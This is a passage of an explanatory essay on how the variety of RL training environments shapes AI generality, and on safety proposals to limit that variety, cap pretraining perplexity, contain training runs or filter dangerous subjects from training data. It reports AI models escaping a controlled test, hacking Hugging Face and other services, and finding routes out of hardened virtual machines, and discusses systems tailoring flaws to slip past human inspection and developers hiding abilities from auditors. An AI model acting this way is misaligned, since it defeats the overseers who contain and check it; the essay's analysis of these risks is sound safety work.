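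In one test of 64 problems, a model trained on varied solutions got mixed results on 35 (54.7%), compared with 30 (46.9%) for a model trained on similar solutions. A difference of five problems is weak evidence for the explanation, though the benefit of varied solutions also appeared in many other comparisons.

### Robots with new objects and new rooms

Variety is easier to see in tests with robots. Working entirely in simulation, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, started with a general-purpose robot model that could pick up household objects about 30% of the time. They trained it with RL on between 1 and 144 tasks, each of which was to pick up a particular object in a particular room.

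Training on a single task made the robot worse at picking up unfamiliar objects, but training on enough tasks made it better. Its success rate rose by up to 58 percentage points over the original model when a familiar object appeared in a new room, and by up to 39 points when the object was new.

The researchers then varied rooms and objects separately. Training in more rooms improved performance in new rooms, but even 16 rooms hardly improved performance on new objects. Training with more objects improved both. A new room mostly changes what the robot sees, while a new object often requires a different grip. This fits the earlier example of shops that differ only in background colour.

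The robot's controls and the laws of physics stayed the same throughout, so Zhang and colleagues would call this task scaling. Korniak and colleagues did not test new controls, so their result does not refute the claim that extra tasks mainly strengthen competence under one set of rules. But it does show that extra tasks can help a lot when they require new ways of acting.

Skills carried over better when the tasks were similar. With one method, success at picking up wine bottles rose from 24% to 44% when the training set grew to include bottle-like objects such as soap dispensers. On another collection, where the tasks differed much more from each other, training on more of them reduced forgetting but did not improve performance on unseen tasks.

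The learning algorithm also affected how much generality the same set of tasks produced. The best results came from methods that train a critic, a separate network that estimates how much future reward an action will bring. Imitating the robot's own successful attempts, without a critic, produced much less improvement on new tasks.

### Transfer between subjects

In several of these experiments, training on one subject improved performance in another. Sancaktar and colleagues found that training on programming problems improved mathematics, and Zeng and colleagues found that training on a mixture of puzzles improved mathematics and programming. But the transfer was not reliable. When Sancaktar and colleagues added 20,000 induction problems to the 25,000 real ones, mathematics scores rose for two models but stayed level or fell slightly for a third.

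Xi and colleagues cite earlier studies as evidence that RL carries over between subjects better than imitating worked solutions, which can erode a model's general abilities. But most of the work they review involved tasks with a single answer. Learning to solve equations, for example, doesn't teach an agent what a particular tool does or how to recover when an action fails, and their own results show that agents can do badly when those things change.

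### New skills or new combinations

Transfer would be easier to predict if we knew what RL adds to a model. RL may only make a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. Yue and colleagues argued this in 2025 because RL often makes a model more likely to solve a problem in a few attempts without increasing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, tested this in an artificial language where they could check every step. They trained a small model from scratch on rules for replacing groups of letters, such as "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". They then used RL to reward it for reducing a long string to the correct single letter. The length of the model's answer was limited, and on harder problems the individual steps would not fit.

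The model learned shortcuts, such as replacing "bae" with "a" in one step instead of turning it into "bc" first. Nobody had shown it this rule or rewarded the shortcut itself. It first improved at the basic steps, then discovered combinations of them, and later reused those combinations on other problems. Before RL, it had solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts.

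Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried training the model to imitate its own successful attempts. It learned faster at first but then stopped improving. Some successful attempts contained invalid steps, which the model copied too. RL also used the failed attempts, so it could discourage steps that appeared more often in failures.

In a similar experiment, Qwen3-4B simplified logical circuits. After RL, it used shortcuts that worked with new variables and handled a pattern that training had never required.

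These results suggest that RL can build new skills by combining old ones, so both sides of the debate are partly right. The new skills depended on what the model had learned before RL, since changing the earlier training affected whether shortcuts emerged. A wider range of environments can put more pressure on a model to combine its skills, but may not help much if the model lacks the skills it needs to combine.

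### How many environments developers use

Developers now use environments in large numbers, though they count them in very different ways:

| Collection | Environments | Tasks | Tasks per environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVE | 400 | generated without limit | no fixed number |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, general tasks | 1,827 | 4,417 | about 2.4 |
| Avalon-M1 | 147 | 2,201,439 | about 15,000 |

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on the Chinese company DeepSeek's language model, describes how an AI agent built the 1,827 environments. For travel planning, for example, the agent collects data on hotels and restaurants and writes tools for searching it. It then invents a simple task, writes one program that solves it and another that checks answers, and makes the task harder step by step. The developers kept only tasks that their model solved at least once in 100 attempts. On a sample of 50 tasks, an earlier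 version of the model got 12% right, and the best of the other companies' models got 62%.

RL on only these synthetic tasks improved the model's results on tests of tool use. The final model also did well in test environments with tools that were not used during RL. This is evidence of transfer to new rules, although the final model's training also included about 50,000 search tasks, 25,000 programming tasks and 6,000 tasks that required running code.

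In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model on only 30,509 of the 2.2 million tasks available to them, or about 1.4%. A program chose environments according to how quickly the model's scores in them were changing. During RL, the average score on 16 held-out tests rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. The researchers were training groups of agents to work together and did not compare different numbers of environments, so variety may account for only part of the gain.

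Other developers start from existing software or websites. According to *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, AgentScaler builds environments from 30,000 programming interfaces, the connections through which one program uses another. *Agent-World* (2026) sorts its environments into more than 2,000 narrow categories, grouped under 20 broad ones. But these categories describe subject matter, so environments in different categories may still work by the same rules.

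### Whether better environments would speed up progress

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) against some people's expectation that AI would advance much faster once developers obtained good RL environments. It pointed out that developers had already been improving their environments in 2024 and 2025, so the existing rate of progress included those gains. A steady trend is usually the sum of many advances, each of which can look like a breakthrough to the people working on it.

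One objection was that companies had only just begun to take environments seriously. Redwood Research replied that any extra effort spent on environments would have to come from other work that was probably almost as useful. It still expected better environments to matter a great deal. It estimated that a billion dollars could buy 10 million environments at $100 each or 100,000 at $10,000 each. It also guessed that training on one hard programming task might cost $10 to $1,000 in computing, so spending a similar amount to build the task could make sense.

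The measured gains in this section fit that view reasonably well. Adding environments usually helped, but often by only a few percentage points, and in the harness experiment 243 environments did worse than 18 well-chosen ones. However, most of the controlled comparisons used small models and at most a few hundred environments, so they can't show what a leading developer would gain from a much larger and better collection.

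A stronger objection is that AI systems could start building good environments for themselves. Redwood Research thought they would struggle to do this without much human help and guessed that it might take about three years. It expected any effect to grow gradually, because AI would help people build mediocre environments long before it could build excellent ones alone.

That estimate now looks too slow. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a process in which one agent sets up the software and tests for a task, several others attempt it, and another inspects the result for errors and loopholes. A repair agent fixes tasks that fail inspection and sends them back for another check. DeepSeek's employees still contribute by submitting examples of the model's failures for the agents to turn into new environments.

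Building environments faster does not by itself refute Redwood Research's main argument, which is about the total rate of progress rather than the supply of environments. Redwood also argued that progress would slow if advances like these stopped, so better environments could be necessary to maintain the existing pace even if they never raised it.

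## The case for limiting training environments, and whether a limit could hold

If richer environments make systems more general, developers can also choose to leave the richness out. Several writers on AI safety have proposed this. They disagree about what to leave out, but the argument they share has five steps:

1. To escape human control, an AI system would need certain general abilities, such as predicting how people will react, making long plans or working out that someone is testing it.
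2. Only rich training produces those abilities.
3. Developers can withhold the kind of richness that matters.
4. The system that results is still useful enough to build.
5. Developers will keep to the limit, including those who would gain by breaking it.

If each step of the argument independently has an 80% chance of being right, the whole argument has only about a 33% chance. That estimate may be too low, because a limit that only partly works could still gain time for safety research.

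The first step applies to loss of control but not to misuse, because a narrow system that designs pathogens could help someone do enormous harm even if it couldn't plan. The evidence on generality mostly supports the second step, since no system trained under a single set of game rules became general. But GPT-3 was also trained under a single set of rules, those of text prediction, so a limit on the variety of rules would have allowed it. A limit on richness therefore has to specify which kind it restricts.

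### What each proposal would withhold

Nick Bostrom discussed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014) under the name "stunting", which means limiting a system's intellectual abilities or the information it can get. A developer might run it on slow hardware, for example, or restrict the data that reaches it. Bostrom argued that a system with too little stunting might find a way to make itself more intelligent, while too much would make it ordinary software. He also warned that a superintelligent system could infer a lot from very little data, perhaps by studying its own code, so developers shouldn't assume it is ignorant of whatever they left out. Existing systems are much weaker at this. XLand's agent learned nothing about contracts or cell biology from coloured spheres, but Bostrom was worried about far more capable systems.

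Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes many separate services in place of one general agent. Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a chip, with limited time and resources. Together the services could cover everything people want, including AI research, without any of them pursuing long-term goals of its own. A service may still need broad knowledge of the world, as a good translator does, but Drexler argued that such knowledge is compatible with doing a bounded task safely.

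Drexler's proposal would require the least sacrifice from developers, because he expected services to be as useful as a general agent. So far, though, developers have found it convenient to train one broad model and use it for everything. The K2 Team, for example, merged five specialist copies of its model into one. A broad model can still work on one bounded task at a time, but then safety depends mostly on how people use the model rather than on limits to its training.

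Evan Hubinger described "STEM AI" in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would examine its internals to check that it wasn't modelling anything else. A model with little information about human behaviour would be worse at tricking people. Hubinger accepted that the model could not do much of what customers want from AI, such as acting as a personal assistant.

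The case for keeping people out of the training data comes largely from Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). One of their arguments is that human checks are less reliable when a system can predict them. Suppose a system proposes bridge designs and engineers approve or reject them. If the system can predict what the engineers will notice, it can find an unsound design that passes inspection, and their approval is no longer an independent test. A system with no model of the engineers might also propose a bad bridge, but it would not have tailored the flaws to escape their notice. Kumar and Garrabrant also acknowledge that it's hard to specify what people want to a system that knows nothing about them. And information about people can enter the training data indirectly. Even a mathematics textbook contains evidence of what its readers find difficult.

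Jacob Cannell's *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022) instead proposes training general agents in a simulated world where they never learn that ours exists. Their world might resemble a historical or fantasy setting without computers, so they would lack the concepts to suspect a simulation. Developers could then see how the agents treat each other when they have no reason to think anyone is testing them, and use the best designs in our world. Developers would only have to withhold knowledge of our world, but they would have to withhold it completely.

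This rules out training on the internet. In an online discussion of such simulations, a critic objected that nobody knew how to make agents learn language from scratch. A defender answered that people could talk to the agents as adults talk to a child, and guessed that this would take at least ten years of data, perhaps from a thousand volunteers each giving a couple of weeks. If each volunteer talked for eight hours a day at 150 words a minute, the agents would hear about a billion words. The K2 Team's largest model trained on about 15,000 times as many tokens. The agents would therefore have to learn much more efficiently than current models do, and the volunteers would have to avoid mentioning electricity.

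More recent proposals target a combination of abilities. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, argued in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Under his proposal, powerful tools with only one or two of these properties would remain legal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. It would have broad knowledge of the world but would not be trained to act.

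| Proposal | What it withholds | The assumption most open to doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's stunting | ability or information | a stunted system is both safe and useful |
| Drexler's services | open-ended tasks | separate services can compete with one broad model |
| Hubinger's STEM AI | data about people | scientific data reveals little about people |
| Cannell's simulated world | all knowledge of our world | agents can become general without human text |
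| Aguirre's tool AI | the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence | governments can enforce the line |

### Unpredictable by design

The case for a limit looks strongest for open-ended systems. Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman argued in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) that control and creativity conflict. People run an open-ended search because it produces results they did not think of, and rules strict enough to make those results predictable may remove the reason for running it. Ivaxi Sheth and colleagues raised similar concerns about newer systems in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (2025).

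If the observer in Hughes and colleagues' definition is a safety inspector who studies the first thousand products and then stops, the novelty condition guarantees that a later product will be harder to predict. The learnability condition is somewhat reassuring, because an inspector who keeps watching will keep improving, but it doesn't guarantee that the inspector will improve fast enough.

OpenAI's hide-and-seek researchers had a small-scale surprise when the seekers learned to ride boxes after the researchers thought there were no new strategies left to find. The surprise did no harm because the boxes were simulated. A developer could prevent such surprises by fixing the range of problems in advance, but would lose the discoveries beyond human knowledge that are the best reason for building an open-ended system.

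### What an inspector would count

If a government limited each developer to 500 training environments, RLVE's 400 puzzle environments would be legal, and so would Avalon-M1's 147, which contain two million tasks. DeepSeek's 1,827 environments would exceed the limit, although they contain only 4,417 tasks. DeepSeek could comply by putting its travel planner and other tools on one simulated computer and calling it a single environment. Limiting the number of tasks would work no better, because RLVE can generate an unlimited number of them.

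Zhang and colleagues' behavioural distance would be a better basis for a limit, since a rule could cap the distance between any two environments. But any measured distance is only a lower bound, so a measurement could prove a violation but not compliance. The rule would also penalise a change of background colour.

An inspector would also have trouble telling training from testing. In Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, Will Brown of Prime Intellect, which runs a hub for sharing environments, points out that the same environment can test a model or train it. A developer might legitimately keep a set of hacking tasks to find out whether its model is dangerous, so the inspector would have to examine the records of each training run to see whether the developer had trained the model on those tasks.

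Brown also describes a way to use environments that would get around a limit on RL. A developer can run a large model in an environment, keep the attempts that the grader scores highly, and train a smaller model to imitate them. The smaller model picks up some of the skill without training in the environment. Records of these attempts look much like other text, and developers already train models on hundreds of billions of tokens of them between pretraining and RL. A limit would therefore have to cover text generated in environments as well as the environments themselves.

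Enforcing a limit gets harder when models write the environments. DeepSeek's agents build, test and repair new ones, so a complete list may not exist when training begins. An inspector could approve the generator, but a language model used as a generator can write about anything it learned in pretraining. Checking a random sample is more promising. If one environment in a thousand broke the rules, an inspector would need to examine about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one, which is feasible with AI help. If one in a million did, the inspector would need to examine about three million. Sampling also assumes that the inspector can recognise a forbidden environment, which still requires defining one.

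OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes a rule that needs no such definition. Whatever environments a frontier RL run uses, the developer would have to produce structured documentation explaining why the run is safe before continuing it. Ideally, this would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation.

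### Capping how well a model predicts text

A single number at the end of pretraining would avoid most of this counting. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed one in November. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and the number is perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ ln p(sᵢ | s₁ … sᵢ₋₁) )

The part of the formula inside the outer brackets is the pretraining loss, the model's error averaged over the N tokens of a test text. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. On a broad test text, perplexity also roughly indicates how much of the text's breadth the model has absorbed.

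Pachocki suggested that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a set milestone. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They want the limits to loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and they want developers to show that they have enough safeguards before passing each one. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that broke it.

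Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the loss doesn't depend on RL. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of an index of general capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
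|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A cap at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's models show the same pattern, since Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a model with a low loss is at least fairly capable, but that a model with a high loss may be capable too.

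Kaplan also expects a cap to push companies towards more RL, possibly on smaller pretrained models, and thinks this could be less safe. Anthropic has thousands of RL environments, and *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, says the company has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, a cap on text prediction would lead companies to enlarge the collections of environments that other proposals would restrict. Anthropic is also concerned that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026).

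The figures show that RL can add a lot of capability without changing the loss. They are weaker evidence about incentives, because companies already have good reason to do as much RL as is worthwhile. A cap would still free computing power that pretraining now uses, and some of that would probably go to RL.

How much this matters depends on how far RL can take a model whose pretraining has stopped improving. Abdulsalam and colleagues' small model built new skills from ones it already had, which suggests that a weak starting model limits what RL can achieve. But Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for further training alone to produce an AI that outperforms human AI researchers. That AI could probably build more capable successors despite the cap.

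Developers could also cheat by hiding a model's abilities. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that gives zero probability to any token containing the letter Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, however capable it is. An auditor would notice that, but a milder version would be harder to spot. Suppose one token in a thousand contains a Z, and the developer makes the model give those tokens 10⁵⁰ times less probability. Each of them adds about 115 to the total error. The average error then rises by 0.115 and the perplexity by 12%, although the model has lost only the ability to use one letter. Auditors would have to read the training programs and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

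Even so, Larsen and colleagues think the cap would do more good than harm. It doesn't cover RL, but they think later rules could, and they expect people to notice the worst cheating. There are much stronger arguments against relying on the cap alone than against having one.

Kaplan would instead track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would verify the results. These measures would detect generality whether it came from text, RL or an environment that another model wrote. But they can only be applied to a trained model, so a developer may exceed a limit before finding out.

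The main alternative is to limit computing power, since a government can see a large data centre more easily than a collection of environments. Aguirre proposed a legal cap of 10²⁷ operations for training a model. But according to Faisal, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than a tenth of that. A METR researcher quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) says perplexity is a better guide than computing power alone, because so much recent progress has come from using computing power more efficiently.

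### Limiting access instead of variety

OpenAI has already restricted its training environments in another way. In July 2026, its models broke out of a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). The company has since cut off live internet access when it trains its most advanced models, which now use a stored version of the web (Kitson, *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, 2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes this kind of containment as the first of several layers of protection.

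A stored copy of the web can hold the same manuals, arguments and computer code as the live one, so the model can learn from almost the same range of text. In Zhang and colleagues' notation, the observations O stay much the same and the transitions T change. An agent that posts a question on a stored forum gets no answer from a real person, and nothing it does to a stored website harms the site's owner. Bostrom would have classed this as boxing rather than stunting.

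A limit on access depends on secure containment, not on the claims that danger requires generality or that developers can withhold generality. OpenAI used its strongest models to attack its own containment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that they found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. OpenAI strengthened its defences before resuming frontier training. As models improve, they will presumably get better at finding such weaknesses, so a limit on access is likely to weaken as the system becomes more general. A successful limit on variety would stop the system from becoming so general.

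However, access is much easier to check than variety. A training run either can or cannot reach the internet, even if finding every hidden route is difficult, and nobody has an equivalent yes-or-no test for variety.

### Whether developers would comply

Cutting off the internet makes training somewhat less realistic, but a developer that limits variety gives up the general capability it is trying to sell. Companies have delayed some work for safety. OpenAI put its largest planned RL runs on hold in August. In September, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, it paused the training and testing of its most capable models, and says that it did so "at a real competitive cost". According to Faisal, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks in November because of concerns about AI improving itself. But these delays were short, and developers would have to give up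 much more under a lasting limit on variety.

Altman and Brockman argue that shared rules are needed so that cautious companies don't fall behind. Rules limiting environments would also have to cover far more companies than the leading laboratories. Prime Intellect wants any company to be able to train models in its own environments, and some firms already use their own products as environments. Cursor, which makes programming software, trained a model inside its editor. Redwood Research estimates that an environment costs $100 to $10,000, so many of these firms could afford hundreds.

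Temporary limits have a further problem, which Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. If companies keep improving their methods while a cap stops them from using the results, the unused progress builds up. Someone could steal it, or a company could catch up very quickly once the cap ended. Environments could build up in the same way, since a developer could keep making them during a ban and train on all of them the day it ended. Larsen and colleagues would therefore prefer to limit progress in training methods too, though they think even a temporary delay could be worthwhile.

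An easier form of restraint would be to keep quiet about which features of an environment encourage general intelligence. One reader of Ngo's 2020 essay asked anyone with a useful insight into this not to publicise it. The reader argued that such knowledge would help people build powerful AI much more than it would help them make it safe, making unsafe systems more likely to come first.

Ngo called this sensible but wanted a high threshold for staying silent. He argued that safety research depends more on good ideas than capabilities research does, because computing power drives much of the progress in capabilities. He added that most of the AI researchers who read such discussions work on safety, and that they had done too little work on the particular ways AGI might arise. He also thought secrecy was uncooperative and made a bad impression on others. He would have withheld a trick that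 made random environments much easier to generate, but he was willing to discuss the importance of training agents together, even though he considered it a central example of the kind of insight the reader had in mind.

Developers have since published much of what Ngo would have withheld. RLVE explains how to make puzzles that adjust to a model's ability, and DeepSeek has described how its agents build environments from scratch. Developers could still keep unpublished methods secret, but these are already public. Unlike Ngo, Pachocki recently chose disclosure, though of a different kind of information. He published OpenAI's perplexity figures, even though competitors can use them to see where the company stands, because he judged that developers needed them to agree on shared safety measures.

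## What happens when training is deliberately narrowed

Limiting what a system is trained on works only if the system is still capable and does not learn what developers left out. Researchers have tested the first condition by training networks on narrow tasks from the start, and the second by removing a subject from language models' training text.

### A skill that networks learned only alongside its parts

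Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) point out in *On the creation of narrow AI* that the best models at mathematics and programming also know about Roman history and home cooking. This may be because broad training is convenient, but some narrow skills may also be very hard to learn from narrow data. The three researchers built a puzzle that requires such a skill.

The puzzle extends the odd-or-even puzzles that Nam and colleagues used. In a small version, the network sees nine bits and three switches, A, B and C. Each switch stands for three positions in the string, and nobody tells the network which. The answer is 1 if the positions belonging to the active switches contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 if they contain an even number. With the string 101100101, the answers might be:

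| Switches on | Positions that count | Number of 1s there | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 8 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 2, 5, 9 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3, 6, 7 | 2 | 0 |
| A, B and C | all nine | 5 | 1 |

A network that can already solve the first three rows can work out the last one from their answers, since 0, 1 and 0 contain an odd number of 1s. A network trained only on the last kind of problem has to find every position at once.

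The real experiment used 64 bits and four switches with four positions each, so the composite task depended on 16 positions. A network that has found 15 of them still gets only half the answers right, because the missing bit has an even chance of flipping the result. There are 635,376 ways to choose four positions out of 64, and almost 500 trillion ways to choose 16. On Ngo's map of the loss landscape, the composite solution is a deep hole in an almost flat plain.

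Of 40 networks trained on the composite task and its four component tasks together, 27 learned the composite task, most within 200 million examples. None of the 40 networks trained on the composite task alone had learned it after two billion examples.

Michaud and colleagues suggest that a network works out the component answers in its first layer and combines them in its second. Networks with only one hidden layer learned the composite task more slowly and in fewer runs (19 out of 40). That is still far more than none, so the component tasks must also help in some way that doesn't require a second layer.

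The researchers call the task "fairly contrived" and don't know whether real tasks show effects this strong. They note that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text. The extra tasks in the experiment were also all parts of the target task, so a developer who knew the parts could have supplied only those four. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that a chemistry model needs recipes in its training data. But nobody has a list of the parts that make up good programming or good chemistry, and a broad collection of text is a way to include them without knowing what they are.

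### Cutting a narrow model out of a broad one

A developer could also train broadly first and then cut away everything except the wanted skill. The usual tool is pruning, which deletes neurons that contribute little. Michaud and colleagues measured the importance of a neuron g for a chosen task as

importance(g) = | average of L(θ) − L(θ without g) |

where L is the network's error on the task and θ stands for its weights. They then deleted neurons in order, starting with the least important.

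Pruning can cleanly remove one skill and keep another only if the two use different neurons. In networks that had learned two unrelated composite tasks, the skills often overlapped. After researchers pruned as much as they could while preserving the network's ability to do the first task, a little further training often restored some of its ability to do the second. The overlap varied a lot with the random starting weights.

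They got a better separation by training the network further on the wanted task with a penalty on every neuron it used:

total = L + λ Σ √(w₁² + w₂² + …)

The sum covers all the neurons, the w's are one neuron's weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A neuron with weights of 3 and 4 adds 5λ. The penalty pushes a neuron's weights toward zero just as hard when they are small as when they are large, so the weights of a neuron that doesn't help with the wanted task shrink to zero. After applying this penalty, the researchers could delete more neurons, and they could not recover the unwanted task.

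They also tried pruning on more natural problems. In one, the goal was a small network that recognises only even handwritten digits. Pruning a large network that recognised all ten digits worked better than training a small one from scratch. It also worked better than distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one's outputs. Of the three methods, only pruning could reliably reach 97% accuracy with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

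The goal with Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, was to make a smaller model that predicts Python code. Pruning followed by some retraining again needed less data than the alternatives. But after enough retraining, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting the ones rated least important. If the model has a separate set of Python neurons, the importance measure did not find it.

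Michaud and colleagues showed an efficient way to make a small specialist language model by pruning, but they did not check what else the pruned models could still do. The specialist may therefore still have abilities that a safety-minded developer would want to remove.

### Where specialists succeed

Some narrow systems excel without any broad training. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shape of a protein, was trained on structures that biologists had determined in the laboratory and on databases of protein sequences, with no general text. In 2020 it won the field's blind prediction contest by a wide margin. AlphaZero needed even less outside data, because it learned entirely from games it played against itself.

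These domains share several features. Their rules are fixed, as in chess or the physics of protein folding. The input contains nearly everything relevant to the answer. A chess position includes all the information needed to choose a move, and AlphaFold gets most of what it needs from the sequences of a protein and its relatives. Training also has a clear target, such as a win or a measured structure, and plenty of examples.

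The domains probably also contain their own component tasks. AlphaZero's first opponents were as weak as it was, so it could learn to win a piece before it had to learn anything subtle. Proteins share short spirals and folded sheets, and a network can learn these from thousands of different structures before it gets any whole structure right. In the odd-or-even puzzle, by contrast, a network got no credit for partial knowledge on the composite examples.

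Programming for customers looks narrow, but the model needs knowledge of the world that the request doesn't contain. Payroll software depends on tax rules, and a hospital rota depends on how nurses work. This fits Michaud and colleagues' observation that developers today usually make a specialist language model by adapting a general one. A system can evidently be both strong and narrow in a self-contained domain, but much of the work companies want AI to do depends on outside knowledge.

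### Removing a subject from the text

A developer might instead keep the training broad but remove one dangerous subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, and measured their knowledge with a public test on related but harmless facts.

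The filter used a list of technical terms that a language model had extracted from about 24,000 documents on the subject. The stricter version removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, which was 8.4% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A gentler version passed the flagged documents from the final stage to a second program, which assessed their content and kept about half of them. Running the filters took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

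The original multiple-choice test could overstate what a model knew, because always picking the longest answer would score 46%, against 25% for guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other language models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each possible answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models' scores on common sense, reading and 53 unrelated school and professional subjects did not noticeably fall.

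Deleting whole documents is wasteful, because a farming article may be lost over a single mention of salmonella. It can also miss a lot, because relevant facts appear in documents about other subjects, as scraps of French did in GPT-2's training data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve biology, the subject most closely related to it.

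A small classifier marked the medical tokens, and the researchers tried two ways of handling them. In one, the model could read the marked tokens, but training ignored its errors in predicting them. In the other, a meaningless placeholder replaced each marked token, so the model never saw it.

The researchers measured the effect by estimating how much computing power an ordinary model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For their largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights, this was about 1/30 of the usual amount after document filtering and 1/7,000 after replacing tokens. The second figure is imprecise and appears to be an extrapolation. The researchers increased model size and training data together, so 1/7,000 of the computing power corresponds to a model with roughly 21 million weights, but the smallest they trained had 61 million.

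The models also scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. On medical questions of the kind people type into a search engine, they answered correctly about a tenth as often as an unfiltered model. They were slightly worse at biology but no worse at other sciences or the humanities. Both kinds of filtering had a greater effect on larger models, at least among the sizes tested.

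Models trained with the placeholder learned to refuse medical questions twice as readily as an unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary questions more often. Rathi and Radford think the models recognised medical questions as material they had never learned. The filtered models could tell medicine from other subjects but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. Document filtering worked less well, and the resulting model refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones.

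### Putting the knowledge back

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further, which is how most safeguards on freely downloadable models fail. O'Brien and colleagues tested their own models against this by training them on 305 million tokens of text on the forbidden subject, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training throughout, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods that developers apply after training, which try to scramble a model's processing of dangerous topics. Further training on Wikipedia articles was enough to undo those methods, but it taught the filtered models nothing dangerous.

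However, the attack was small compared with the original training. It took about 17 hours on two processors and used one token for every 1,800 in the original training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone able to run it could afford to run it for longer. They expect obtaining the text to be harder, since the set of documents and test questions they used cost its makers over $200,000.

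Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models on medical papers until they caught up with an unfiltered model. Their largest model needed 13 times as many tokens to catch up after placeholder filtering, and 1.5 times as many after document filtering, as it did after a leading method for removing knowledge from a finished model. Larger models needed less retraining in proportion to their original training.

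A filtered model can be given the missing facts in its input, without any training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. The filtered models did well when they could read the relevant summary, because filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read a paper and use its contents. Scrambling the models' processing prevented this, so the two defences are useful together. But no combination of defences held up when a model was both trained further and given the facts.

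This matters less when a person can find the dangerous paper with a search engine, because a model that only repeats the paper adds little. It matters more when the model can combine many papers and work out something that none of them states. The models in these experiments were too weak to do that, but current models are not.

### Models that have never read about the present

A more drastic way to narrow a model's training is to use only text written before a certain date. Some researchers do this to test forecasting, since a model that has already read about an event can't be fairly tested on predicting it. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes models trained on Polish from before 1918, lists several families of models with date cutoffs, including one with a separate model for every year from 1999 to 2024. Instructing a modern model to act as if its knowledge ended earlier is not a reliable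 substitute because, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), later knowledge can still affect its answers.

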